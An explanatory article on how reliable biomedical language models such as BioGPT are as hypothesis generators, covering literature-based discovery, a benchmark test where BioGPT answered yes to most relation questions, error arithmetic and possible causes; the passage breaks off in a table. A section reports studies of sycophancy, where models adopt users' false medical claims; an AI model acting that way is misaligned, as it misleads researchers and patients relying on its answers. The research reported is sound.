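# The reliability of biomedical language models as hypothesis generators

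## What does it mean to use a language model as a biomedical hypothesis generator?

A biomedical language model is a program that has learned, from a large collection of medical and biological writing, to predict which words are likely to come next. Some researchers use these models to generate hypotheses. In the simplest version, a researcher asks the model whether two concepts, such as a gene and a disease, are related, and treats a "yes" as an idea worth testing in a laboratory or clinic. The practice belongs to literature-based discovery, a field several decades older than the models, in which researchers combine published findings to look for unstated links between concepts.

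*Data-Driven Hypothesis Generation in Clinical Research* (Jing, Cimino and colleagues, 2024) defines a hypothesis as an educated guess about the relationships among several variables. It distinguishes generating a hypothesis from solving a problem. A doctor with a case is looking for one of a few correct answers, whereas a researcher generating a hypothesis is still looking for a problem to work on and has no known answers to check against. Hypothesis generators are therefore hard to evaluate, because a plausible wrong idea looks much like a plausible right one until someone runs the experiment.

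### Swanson's A-B-C model

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson introduced the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for conclusions that follow from published findings but that nobody has published, because the findings belong to separate specialties. His first example linked dietary fish oil to Raynaud's disease, a condition in which the small blood vessels of the fingers narrow too much in the cold.

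One set of papers reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a fatty acid in fish oil, can lower blood viscosity. A separate set reported abnormally high blood viscosity in patients with Raynaud's disease. Together they suggest that fish oil (A) might help patients with Raynaud's (C) by lowering blood viscosity, the middle term (B). Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on fish oil and the blood with 34 on how similar blood changes might relieve Raynaud's, and found that the two groups were connected by logic but not by citations. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, explain that when two literatures do not cite each other, and other papers seldom or never cite them together, quite possibly nobody has noticed what they jointly imply.

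A controlled trial at Albany Medical College soon supported the prediction, as Swanson (1989) noted in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. According to the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil and then exposed them to cold. After six weeks, the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 46. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form that occurs without an underlying disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of 11 on fish oil, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit, so this small trial supported the prediction only for primary Raynaud's.

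The chain from A to C is only a reason to investigate. A might change B too little to matter, or B might be a by-product of the disease that plays no part in causing it. Swanson and Smalheiser wanted to "call attention to an apparently unnoticed association that may be worth investigating", and did not think that joining two links proved a third. An association also doesn't show whether a drug would help or harm patients. In another of their examples, clinical and epidemiological evidence suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but one of the indirect links they found suggested that it might worsen patients' cognition.

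Their software, Arrowsmith, took the titles of papers on A and on C from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical literature that then held 8 million records. It listed the words that both sets of titles shared and dropped about 5,000 uninformative ones. A human expert judged the rest. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, call the method's two variants open and closed discovery. In open discovery, the researcher supplies only A, and the system looks for middle terms and then for possible Cs. In closed discovery, the researcher supplies both A and C, and the system looks for terms that might connect them. Open discovery is harder to use in practice because each middle term leads to many more terms, and the list of candidates soon grows too long for anyone to read.

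### From a sentence to a pair of concepts

A system needs candidate hypotheses in a standard form to sort them automatically, usually as pairs of concepts. *Dyport* (Tyagin and Safro, 2024), a benchmark for hypothesis-generation systems, uses the connection between two concepts as its main unit of analysis. In this form, "Fish oil may relieve Raynaud's disease by thinning the blood" becomes (fish oil, Raynaud's disease). The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a shared medical vocabulary, assigns each concept a code, so different names for one drug count as one concept.

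This conversion drops the mechanism, the direction of the effect, and whether fish oil helps or harms. Tyagin and Safro acknowledge that some discoveries cannot be expressed as a pair, and say they leave out direction partly so that more systems can be compared.

Many such pairs together form a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are concepts and whose links are recorded relations between them. In the Dyport graph, two concepts are linked if an expert-curated database records their association and at least one MEDLINE abstract mentions both. A hypothesis is a link that the graph does not yet contain, and a graph system's task is to estimate which missing links are likely to be real.

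There are several ways to do that. The simplest relies on counting. Serial KinderMiner, a search tool that Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025), in *SKiM-GPT*, build on, checks whether A and B turn up in the same abstracts more often than chance would explain, does the same for B and C, and proposes a link between A and C when both associations pass. Other systems represent each concept as a list of numbers, that is, as a point in space. TransE, one of the older methods of this kind, also represents each type of relation as a step from one point to another, and scores a proposed link by

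$$s(h, r, t) = \Vert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \Vert$$

where h is the first concept, r the relation and t the second concept. In words: start at h, take the step r, and measure how far you land from t. Training moves the points around until recorded links have short distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fish oil sits at (1, 2) and the relation "lowers" is the step (3, −1). The step ends at (4, 1). If blood viscosity sits at (4, 1.5), it is 0.5 away, and the system ranks it well above a concept at (0, 5), which is about 5.7 away. Nothing in this arithmetic amounts to a yes or a no. The system produces an ordering, and the user decides how far down the list to go.

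### What a biomedical language model learns

BioGPT, which Microsoft researchers released in 2022, is a convenient example because its makers described its training in detail. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *BioGPT*, collected 15 million titles and abstracts from PubMed, the public search engine for biomedical papers, and trained a network of 347 million adjustable numbers (parameters) on them from scratch. This stage is called pre-training. The network receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the quantity that training minimizes is

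$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(s_j \mid s_1, \dots, s_{j-1})$$

and this sum contains no term for whether a sentence is true. Truth enters only indirectly, to the extent that true statements are common in the abstracts.

In one of the samples Luo and colleagues published, BioGPT was given the drug name "Apricitabine" and produced a fluent description of an approved treatment for blood cancers. GPT-2, the general-purpose model they compared it with, produced text that drifted into depression research. BioGPT's text reads like pharmacology by comparison, but it gets the drug's use wrong, since apricitabine is an experimental HIV drug.

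Fine-tuning is a second, shorter round of training on examples of the task the model will perform. For question answering, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned BioGPT on the *PubMedQA* dataset (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019). Each item pairs a question with a context, which is a published abstract without its conclusion. The question is the paper's title or is derived from it, for instance whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards. The answer (yes, no or maybe) summarizes the missing conclusion. Experts labeled 1,000 items, and another 211,300 are artificially generated. Luo and colleagues rewrote each label as a sentence, "the answer to the question given the context is yes", so that the task was still to continue a text. The fine-tuned model reached 78.2% accuracy, a record at the time.

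That figure measures reading comprehension. In PubMedQA, the model is given text from the abstract of the study that answers the question, and has to work out which answer the results support. Someone with a new hypothesis has no such abstract to supply, because the study has not been done yet.

Retrieval is another way to give a model information, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. A separate program finds relevant documents or graph links and gives them to the model along with the question. Freeman and colleagues' SKiM-GPT system, for example, searches PubMed for abstracts that mention the terms of a hypothesis, discards the irrelevant ones, and has a large language model score the hypothesis from −2 (the abstracts strongly refute it) to +2 (they strongly support it). The system filters the abstracts because a text search can match the wrong meaning of a term. "AHR", for instance,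 is both the name of a gene and an abbreviation for "adjusted hazard ratio".

### Judging, ranking and writing

People use the phrase "hypothesis generation" for at least three different jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

In judging, the user supplies both concepts and asks a relation question, which is whether the two are related. The model answers yes, no or something less definite. This resembles closed discovery, which Thilakaratne and colleagues describe as a way to test hypotheses. Strictly speaking, the model has not generated a hypothesis, because the user chose the pair. It becomes a generator when a researcher gives it thousands of pairs and keeps those that get a yes. The reliability of the hypotheses kept then depends on how often the model answers no to unrelated pairs.

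Ranking is less demanding than giving a yes-or-no answer for each pair. The system scores many pairs and does well if related pairs tend to score higher than the others, even if all the scores are high. A language model could in principle rank pairs too, if the user compared the probabilities it assigns to "yes" instead of reading its printed answers. A model that answers yes to every pair might therefore still rank them usefully, although its printed answers would not show this.

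A language model used to write hypotheses composes them in prose, and may also choose the concepts and propose a mechanism. *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in scientific research, traces this newer line of work to literature-based discovery and to research on inductive reasoning. In one approach it describes, language models produce many candidate rules, and those that fail a check are filtered out. When a language model also does the filtering, it is judging candidates as well as writing them, and if it approves nearly all of them, the filter removes few of them.

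Most of the evidence on false positives is about judging, including the BioGPT test by Tyagin and Safro, in which most of the model's clear answers were yes. Much of the evidence on ranking comes from graph systems. Laboratory confirmations of ideas that a model composed are evidence about writing, and scientists have usually chosen among the ideas before testing them. These confirmations therefore don't show how the same model would answer a long list of relation questions.

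### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is the standard way to show a judge's mistakes. It is a table that compares the model's answers with the correct ones. The example below uses invented numbers for a model that has answered relation questions about 100 pairs. Of these, 20 are related and 80 are negative pairs, which the test treats as unrelated.

| Invented example | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
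|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Negative pairs | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all pairs asked about that are truly related, here 20%. Recall is the share of related pairs that get a yes, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of negative pairs (those the test counts as unrelated) that get a yes, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Precision is the share of yes answers that are right, here 18 of 58, or about 31%. A laboratory that tested all 58 yes answers would run 40 experiments on negative pairs, which recall alone does not show. Precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure from one test does not carry over to a setting where related pairs are rarer.

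A pair in the table usually counts as negative because no relation is on record, so if the model predicts a true relation that nobody has found yet, the prediction counts as a false positive. The table also covers every question only if the model always gives a clear yes or no. If it answers "maybe" to some questions, its coverage, the share of questions with a confident answer, falls below 100%, and the four cells describe only the confident answers.

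It helps to compare any such result with the always-yes baseline, the score of a program that answers yes to every question. In the invented example, that program would have 100% recall, a 100% false-positive rate and 20% precision. Freeman and colleagues tested the small model that decides which abstracts are relevant, using 72 abstracts of which 48 were relevant. Before fine-tuning, it had 92% recall and 70% precision. A program that kept every abstract would have had 100% recall and only slightly lower precision, 67%. The model had kept 19 of the 24 irrelevant abstracts, a false-positive rate of 79%. Fine-tuning on 105 labeled examples reduced the 19 to 8 and raised recall slightly, to 96%.

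## What happened when BioGPT was asked whether two concepts are related?

Tyagin and Safro first reported their test of BioGPT in a December 2023 preprint, and *BMC Bioinformatics* published the paper in June 2024 with that passage almost unchanged. Most of the paper is about the Dyport benchmark and the graph systems they ran on it, and the BioGPT experiment takes up about a page of the discussion. They asked the model whether two concepts were related, which is the simplest way of using a language model to generate hypotheses. BioGPT dates from 2022 and is small and old by the standards of late 2026.

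### A question without an abstract

Tyagin and Safro chose BioGPT because it was recent, open source and easy to obtain, and because it had fine-tuned versions that did well on standard tasks. They used the version fine-tuned on PubMedQA. It answers yes, no or maybe, so a program can sort the answers and count them in a confusion matrix. A model with only pre-training would probably have continued the question with more prose, and someone would have had to decide whether it meant yes.

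Every query took the form "Is there a relationship between [term 1] and [term 2]?" PubMedQA questions each come with an abstract as context, but a new hypothesis has no abstract. The researchers therefore looked up both terms in the Metathesaurus, the thesaurus at the core of the UMLS vocabulary, and joined the two definitions into a passage that looked somewhat like an abstract.

The sample prompt asks about F1-ATPase and pyridoxal phosphate. F1-ATPase is the working part of the enzyme complex that makes ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. Pyridoxal phosphate is the active form of vitamin B6. After the question, the prompt gives the label "context:" and defines both terms. The first definition names the five subunits of F1-ATPase. The second describes pyridoxal phosphate as a coenzyme, or helper molecule, in the production of amino acids, neurotransmitters and other substances.

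Neither definition, as printed, mentions the other concept. Someone with only this passage would learn what the two concepts are, but not whether one affects the other. The paper doesn't report how BioGPT answered this prompt or whether the pair counted as related or negative.

### Mostly yes, when the answer was clear

The queries contained equal numbers of related and negative pairs. BioGPT answered "maybe" or gave both a yes and a no for about 40% of them. Tyagin and Safro report that the "overwhelming majority" of its confident answers were yes. Because so many of those answers were false positives, they judged BioGPT "not usable in the discovery setting".

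They show the confident answers as a confusion matrix in a figure, but their text omits the four counts and the total number of queries. It also omits the publication years of the pairs in this run and how they chose the negative pairs. (For the graph systems, they made negative pairs by replacing one concept with another of the same type, and they may have done the same here.) Readers therefore can't calculate the exact precision, recall or false-positive rate from the text, but if nearly all the confident answers were yes, the possible values are limited.

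### Why precision ends up near 50%

A hypothetical run has 1,000 queries, 500 about related pairs and 500 about negative pairs. As in the experiment, 40% get no confident answer. These 400 are split equally between the two groups, and 95% of the remaining 600 answers are yes. All the numbers except the 40% and the 1:1 ratio are invented.

| Illustrative example | Yes | No | No confident answer | Total |
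|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related pairs | 290 | 10 | 200 | 500 |
| Negative pairs | 280 | 20 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 570 | 30 | 400 | 1,000 |

This model's precision is 51% (290 of 570), one percentage point above the 50% that always answering yes would score on the same queries. It also leaves 400 queries unanswered. Among confident answers, its recall is 97% (290 of 300), but its false-positive rate is almost as high, at 93% (280 of 300).

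Moving the 30 no answers around hardly changes the precision. Let r be recall and f the false-positive rate, both counted among confident answers only, and let y be the share of confident answers that are yes. If the two groups are the same size, then y is the average of r and f, and

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r}{r+f} = \frac{r}{2y} \le \frac{1}{2y}$$

because recall cannot exceed 1. With y at 95%, the ceiling is 52.6%, which the model reaches only if all 30 no answers go to negative pairs. If all 30 go to related pairs, precision falls to 47.4%. With y at 90%, the range widens only to between 44% and 56%. A model that says yes this often can't have a precision far from 50% on a balanced set, however much it knows about biology.

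The 50% comes from the test's ratio of negative to related pairs. Tyagin and Safro used ten negative pairs for every related one for the graph systems. At that ratio, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 9%.

The example assumes that the 1:1 ratio of related to negative pairs in the original queries also held among those that got a confident answer, but it may not have. If 300 of the 400 unanswered queries concerned negative pairs, 400 related pairs and 200 negative ones would remain, and a model that said yes to all of them would have a precision of 67%. Its yes answers would still carry no information, but its failures to answer would, because they would mostly involve negative pairs.

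Even then, BioGPT would have been bad at rejecting negative pairs. If 400 queries go unanswered, at least 100 of the 500 negative pairs must get a confident answer. If 95% of the confident answers are "yes", only 30 are "no". So even if all 30 went to negative pairs, at least 70 of those 100 would get a "yes", which makes the false-positive rate among confident answers at least 70%.

### Was the test fair to the model?

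The experiment may not have measured what BioGPT had learned about biomedical relations, for several reasons. The most obvious is that the input differed from anything in its question-answering training.

| | Fine-tuning on PubMedQA | The relation test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A paper's title, or a question derived from it | "Is there a relationship between" two terms |
| Context | An abstract without its conclusion | Two thesaurus definitions |
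| Evidence in the context | The results of a relevant study | Usually none |
| Correct answer | What the study concluded | Whether the pair counts as related in the benchmark |

Luo and colleagues had adapted BioGPT closely to the PubMedQA format. Besides training it on the questions, they inserted nine "virtual tokens" between the context and the answer. These are strings of numbers that don't correspond to any word, and training adjusts them until they steer the model toward the right kind of output. They had been adjusted for abstracts, so when BioGPT was given definitions instead, it may have defaulted to a habitual answer or failed to give a definite one.

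There may also have been a smaller mismatch. The sample prompt, as printed, starts with the question, whereas the format of Luo and colleagues puts the label "question:" first. The example input for Microsoft's *BioGPT-Large-PubMedQA*, a larger model fine-tuned for the same task, also starts with the label. Tyagin and Safro may have left the label out only when they wrote up the prompt, so the printed version is weak evidence of a mismatch.

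The study doesn't report testing BioGPT on the same pairs without context, on well-studied pairs with real abstracts, or with a different wording of the question. BioGPT's failure could therefore come from poor knowledge or unfamiliar input. If it had told related pairs from negative ones when given real abstracts and failed only when given definitions, the input format would be the likely cause.

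This mismatch is hard to avoid, though, because anyone who uses this version of BioGPT for discovery has to replace the abstract with something else, and definitions are a reasonable choice. The objection therefore weakens the experiment as a measure of BioGPT's knowledge much more than it weakens the advice not to use the model this way.

### Printed answers and hidden probabilities

A more serious gap is that the experiment used only the words BioGPT printed. For question answering, Luo and colleagues had the model print the most probable next token at each step, a method called greedy search. Suppose, with invented numbers, BioGPT gives "yes" a probability of 85% for a related pair and 55% for a negative pair. It would print "yes" both times, but a user who accepted a "yes" only when its probability was above 70% would separate the two pairs.

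Tyagin and Safro report no such threshold for BioGPT. They judged the graph systems by whether related pairs scored higher than negative ones, which requires no cutoff. In the benchmark's code repository, they ask anyone testing a model to supply a numerical likelihood that two terms are connected. Their published scores cover six graph systems but not BioGPT, so the experiment can't show that BioGPT ranks pairs worse than those systems do. A graph system with a badly chosen cutoff would also label nearly every pair as related.

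The probabilities might equally have been useless. The many "maybe" answers suggest that the probability of "yes" varied between queries, but it could have varied with the length of the definitions or the familiarity of the terms rather than with whether the concepts were related.

### What counts as a relationship?

The wording of the question also favors a yes. Cells use ATP to make pyridoxal phosphate, and F1-ATPase helps to make ATP, so a biochemist could reasonably say that pyridoxal phosphate and F1-ATPase are related. Almost any two molecules in a cell can be linked this way, given enough intermediate steps.

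The benchmark's related pairs are connected in different ways. Examples in Tyagin and Safro's repository include two cancer drugs, acalabrutinib and venetoclax; the diabetes drug dapagliflozin and a dangerous complication, euglycemic diabetic ketoacidosis; and the gene PIK3CA and the cancer drug copanlisib. "A relationship" has to cover all of these. A narrower question, such as whether a drug inhibits a particular protein, would give the model a clearer basis for a negative answer, but Tyagin and Safro tried only the broad one.

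Some negative pairs may also be real relations that nobody has recorded. In the illustrative run, about half of the 280 false positives would have to be real relations for precision to reach 75%. Missing records could explain a few of the errors, but they are unlikely to explain a pattern this strong.

The queries may also have overlapped with BioGPT's training data. Luo and colleagues trained the model on PubMed records updated before 2021, and Tyagin and Safro tested their graph systems mainly on relations from 2016 onward. If the BioGPT queries came from the earlier part of that period, the training data may have included abstracts that mention the related pairs. That could have helped the model answer yes for those pairs, but any yes answers for the negative pairs would still be errors. With such overlap, the test would also have partly measured recall of published findings instead of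 the ability to predict new ones.

### The verdict after these objections

If a researcher used this method to screen thousands of concept pairs with this version of BioGPT and kept those that got a yes, nearly every pair that got a clear answer would remain. The unfamiliar context and the vague question may explain why yes was such a frequent answer, but they don't make a yes any more informative.

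The experiment also shows that a good PubMedQA score is little evidence that a model is reliable for this use. BioGPT had set a record on PubMedQA, yet when it was given only definitions, it gave the same answer to nearly every relation question it answered clearly.

Tyagin and Safro put the experiment under the heading "Large language models for scientific discovery", but one small model and one prompt can't show what language models in general can do. BioGPT may also still have learned something about which concepts belong together. Because the model is open, anyone can check this by recording the probability of "yes" for each pair and counting how often a related pair scores above a negative one. A result near 50% would mean that the probabilities are as uninformative as the printed answers, while a much higher one would mean that the model had useful information that didn't appear in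 its printed answers.

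## Why would such a model say yes so often?

Tyagin and Safro report that most of BioGPT's clear answers were yes, but they did not test why. The likely causes are the labels in the model's question-answering training, the literature it was pretrained on, the wording of the relation question, and a context that defines both concepts but gives no evidence about how they relate. Most of the evidence on these causes comes from other models and other tasks, and much of this section is therefore inference.

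### Training labels

Jin and colleagues built PubMedQA from the titles of papers. About 760,000 articles in PubMed have a question as their title, and about 120,000 of those also have an abstract divided into parts such as "Results" and "Conclusions". The conclusion usually answers the title, so the same authors wrote both the question and the answer. Two medical students labeled 1,000 of these questions. One could read the conclusion and the other could not, and they discussed the cases where they disagreed.

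A thousand questions are few for training, so Jin and colleagues also wrote a program that turns statement titles into questions. It turns "Spontaneous electrocardiogram alterations predict ventricular fibrillation in Brugada syndrome" into a question by putting "Do" at the front and a question mark at the end, and it records the answer as yes. It records a no only when the title's verb is negative. For example, a title stating that liver grafts from selected older donors "do not have" significantly more of a certain injury becomes a question about whether they do, with the answer no. Few titles have negative verbs, and the program never records a maybe.

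| | Labeled by experts | Made by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 211,300 |
| Yes | 55.2% | 92.8% |
| No | 33.8% | 7.2% |
| Maybe | 11.0% | 0% |

The program assigns labels based on the grammar of the title, regardless of whether the study found an effect. For example, the title "Drug X fails to reduce pain" would become "Does drug X fail to reduce pain?", and the answer would be yes.

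Luo and colleagues trained BioGPT on both kinds of question. They used 450 of the expert-labeled questions for training, 50 for validation and 500 for the final test. They say they also fine-tuned on 61,200 unlabeled questions and on the machine-made set, which has about 470 questions for every expert-labeled one used for training. They mention two-stage fine-tuning and "noisy labels" but give no details. Jin and colleagues trained their model on the machine-made questions first and the expert-labeled ones last. If Luo and colleagues kept that order, the answer was yes for only about 55% of the last questions BioGPT trained on, which may have undone some of its earlier lean toward yes.

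There is some direct evidence that models learn to favor yes from this dataset. Jin and colleagues trained a BiLSTM, an older type of network, on the expert-labeled questions alone. Its accuracy was 55.16%, while always answering yes would have scored 55.20%. Its macro-F1, which averages over the three possible answers and so penalizes a model that never uses one of them, was 23.97, compared with 23.71 for always answering yes. The network had evidently learned to answer yes to almost everything. BioBERT, a much stronger model, reached only 57.0% accuracy with the same training.

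BioGPT did much better than that when it had real abstracts. Its 78.2% accuracy is 23 percentage points above the always-yes baseline and about level with the 78.0% that one of the medical students scored without seeing the conclusions. (The student who could see them scored 90.4%.) The larger version, BioGPT-Large, reached 81.0%. Luo and colleagues don't break these scores down by answer, but BioGPT must have correctly answered "no" or "maybe" at least 115 times out of a possible 224, because it got 391 of the 500 test questions right and only 276 have the answer "yes".

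So BioGPT could still say no despite the labels. If the labels help explain its behavior on relation questions, something different about those questions must also have contributed. The label shares are documented, but their effect on BioGPT's relation answers is an inference that nobody has tested by retraining the model with different labels.

### The published literature

BioGPT was first trained to continue 15 million PubMed abstracts. Researchers study pairs of concepts that they already suspect are related, so two concepts that share an abstract usually are. Hardly anyone publishes a paper to report that two arbitrarily chosen molecules are unrelated. Abstracts therefore give a model very little training text about pairs like the negative ones in a benchmark.

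Publication then filters what researchers find. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) lists publication bias among the problems with scientific training data and reports that studies with statistically significant findings are up to three times as likely to be published as those with null results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a count of more than 4,600 papers from many disciplines, in which the share reporting positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Lee also cites a comparison of ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the result. In that study, 96% of the ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Some of this very large gap could come from differences in the hypotheses that people choose to register.

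It is less clear what a language model learns from this, because the literature has no single rate of "yes". PubMedQA's two sets of questions both come from PubMed, yet the answer is yes for 93% of one set and 55% of the other, only because the first was built from statement titles and the second from question titles. Abstracts also contain many sentences reporting no significant difference, even when the paper's main result is positive.

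Lee argues that language models inherit the bias and will overestimate how often experiments succeed, but states that the paper contains no empirical validation. Lee proposes a test in which researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show a model only what was known at the start of each, and ask for the probability of success. If Lee is right, the model will give probabilities that are too high for the trials that failed. Lee also cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions. This suggests that training on negative results helps, which is a weaker claim than saying their absence biases a model toward yes.

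The closest thing to a real test is evidence against the idea that training on the literature makes models expect success. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biological hypotheses, exactly half of which were true. Each was narrow, for example that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells, and the prompt stated what measurement would count as support. The model saw up to 16 results from related experiments and then gave a probability that the hypothesis was true. If the idea were right, those probabilities should have been too high.

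GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 both gave probabilities that were too low. Hypotheses turned out true more often than the probabilities implied, which Igoe and colleagues call underconfidence. The probabilities still separated true hypotheses from false ones to some extent, since a true hypothesis got a higher probability than a false one about 74% of the time with GPT-5.6-sol and 75% with Claude Opus 5. But by the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, neither model was significantly better than answering 50% every time.

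One reason may be that the models had a reasonable idea of how rare such effects are. In two of the three datasets Igoe and colleagues used, only about 9% to 10% of measurements show the effect, and the benchmark raises this to 50% by design. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made the models worse at ranking the hypotheses. Much of the evidence in the prompts was also inconclusive (88% of the results in the drug dataset), which could have lowered the probabilities.

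This is good evidence against the idea that any model trained on scientific writing will tend to say yes. It is much weaker evidence about BioGPT, which is far smaller, had no experimental results to go on, and had to answer a vague question in one word. Publication bias remains a plausible cause of BioGPT's frequent yes answers, but nobody has tested it.

### The wording of the question

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, a habit called acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the effect in humans. If language models had picked up the same habit from human writing, they would report a relationship more often when asked "Is there a relationship between X and Y?" than when asked to choose between "related" and "unrelated".

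Braun tested this with five general-purpose models on nine tasks that used legal texts in English, German and Polish. Braun worded each question in several ways, for instance asking neutrally whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void", asking "Is this clause valid?", and asking whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was valid. If the models tended to acquiesce, they should have endorsed "valid" more often under the yes-or-no wording than under the neutral one. The table gives shares of the 3,394 English questions, calculated from Braun's counts.

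| Model | Neutral wording: chose the second option (such as "void") | Yes-or-no wording: said no | "Do you disagree" wording: said no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 41% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 20% | 62% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 12% | 29% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48% | 63% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 63% | 43% |

In English, every model rejected the first option more often in yes-or-no questions than in neutral ones. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option for 37% of the neutral questions but said no to 63% of the yes-or-no versions. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

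Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no", regardless of its meaning in context, because four of the five also answered "no" to the "disagree" wording more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. That comparison is questionable. A consistent model that judged a clause valid would answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so it would answer "no" about as often as it had chosen "valid" under the neutral wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would be 86% of the time, but it answered "no" 41% of the time. All five models answered "no" less often than a consistent model would have. The counts fit a tendency to reject whatever claim the question contains at least as well as they fit a bias toward the word "no".

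On either reading, a plain relation question should get more "no" answers from these models, but BioGPT did the opposite. The result may not carry over to BioGPT, because the texts were legal, Braun tried only one phrasing per condition, and the models had all been trained to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues describe no such training for BioGPT. They did find that wording made a small difference to BioGPT in another task, extracting drug-target relations from text. Changing a fixed phrase in the prompt from "we have that" to "we can conclude that" raised its score from 36.95 to 38.16 out of 100.

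BioGPT had also encountered questions like the relation question before. In a sample of 200 expert-labeled PubMedQA questions, Jin and colleagues found that 18% asked whether a factor was related to an outcome, such as whether a type of bone tissue is related to the stability of small dental screws. Each of those questions came with an abstract that answered it.

Sycophancy is a different tendency, in which a model adopts the user's stated view. The arithmetic examples in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) show why it needs careful measurement. If a user says they believe 18 − 12 is 6 and asks what the model believes, the model may agree, but it would presumably have said 6 anyway. Only agreement with a wrong belief, such as that the answer is 5, is a sign of sycophancy.

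Medical studies use similar designs. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) either put a false medical claim in the question or had the user dispute the model's first answer. When a model got a question with an embedded claim wrong, a second language model judged whether the answer had adopted that claim, since the model could also have been wrong for other reasons. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) cites a finding that larger models resist this pressure better, although models that reason at length may rationalize the user's false belief. It also cites evidence that training a model to be warmer makes it more likely to endorse incorrect beliefs.

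Sycophancy is a poor explanation of the BioGPT result because Tyagin and Safro's question stated no belief for the model to agree with. At most, asking about a relationship hints that there may be one. But sycophancy could easily affect the answers a researcher gets from a modern chatbot used for the same job. If the researcher writes "I think this gene drives this disease. Are they related?", a yes is weaker evidence of a relationship than a yes to the question alone.

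### A context with no evidence in it

The remaining possible explanation is that BioGPT was given a pair of definitions instead of an abstract. In Jin and colleagues' sample of PubMedQA questions, 96.5% required reasoning about quantities, and most required comparing groups. One example compared how many patients had an irregular heartbeat after surgery, which was 16% in a statin group and 33% in the group without statins. BioGPT had learned to answer questions from data like these, but the definitions contained none.

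Bayes' rule shows what a well-calibrated model would do in that position. The odds of yes against no, once the model has the context, are

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{no} \mid \text{context})} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} \times \frac{P(\text{context} \mid \text{yes})}{P(\text{context} \mid \text{no})}$$

The first factor on the right is the odds of yes before any evidence, which the model can only get from its training. The second is how much more likely the context would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. If the context is equally likely either way, the second factor is 1 and the final odds equal the training odds. Those odds are about 13 to 1 in favor of yes in the machine-made questions (92.8 divided by 7.2) and about 1.6 to 1 in the expert-labeled ones.

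The difference between 13 and 1.6 would not change what BioGPT prints, because it prints only its most probable answer, which would be yes in both cases. A model that had learned only the experts' shares would give yes a probability of just 55% each time, but it would still print yes to every question with an uninformative context. If a real abstract makes the second factor far enough below 1, the same model will print no. This would explain how BioGPT could do well on PubMedQA and still print yes to nearly every relation question that it answered clearly.

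By the same argument, the definitions and the training labels together explain the frequent "yes" answers. When the context is uninformative, the model falls back on a default answer, which depends on the labels it was trained on. If most of those labels had been "no", the same definitions would have produced mostly "no" answers.

But this explanation doesn't account for BioGPT's failure to give a clear answer about 40% of the time. A model that simply fell back on the label shares in its training data would never print "maybe", the least common label in both sets. Something in the definitions or the names must have changed its probabilities. Names alone can do this in other models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* cites work in which models inferred what an invented drug does from the form of its name. Whether anything similar happened in BioGPT is unknown.

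### An experiment that would separate the causes

BioGPT is open and small enough to retrain several times. Luo and colleagues pre-trained it on eight V100 graphics processors, which are now old hardware. The experiment would vary the four suspected causes one at a time, using the same list of related and negative pairs throughout. For each pair, it would record the printed answer and the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "maybe".

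Researchers would test the effect of the labels by fine-tuning copies of the same pre-trained model on sets that differ only in their share of yes answers. The machine-made questions include about 15,200 with the answer no, enough for three sets of 16,000 questions with 93%, 50% and 7% yes answers. They would test the effect of context by asking about each pair with no context, with the two definitions, and with an abstract on an unrelated subject. They would also ask about well-studied pairs with an abstract that reports a relation or one that reports none, to check that each copy can still use evidence. They would test the effect of wording by comparing "Is there a relationship between X and Y?" with "Are X and Y unrelated?" and with a choice between "related" and "unrelated", in both orders.

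The shortage of null results in the literature is the most expensive cause to test, because it means pre-training the model again. One way would be to duplicate abstracts with null results in the pre-training data until they were as common as abstracts with positive results, and then fine-tune the new model on the balanced labels.

| Suspected cause | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training labels | The copy trained on 7% yes answers says no to most pairs, given the same definitions |
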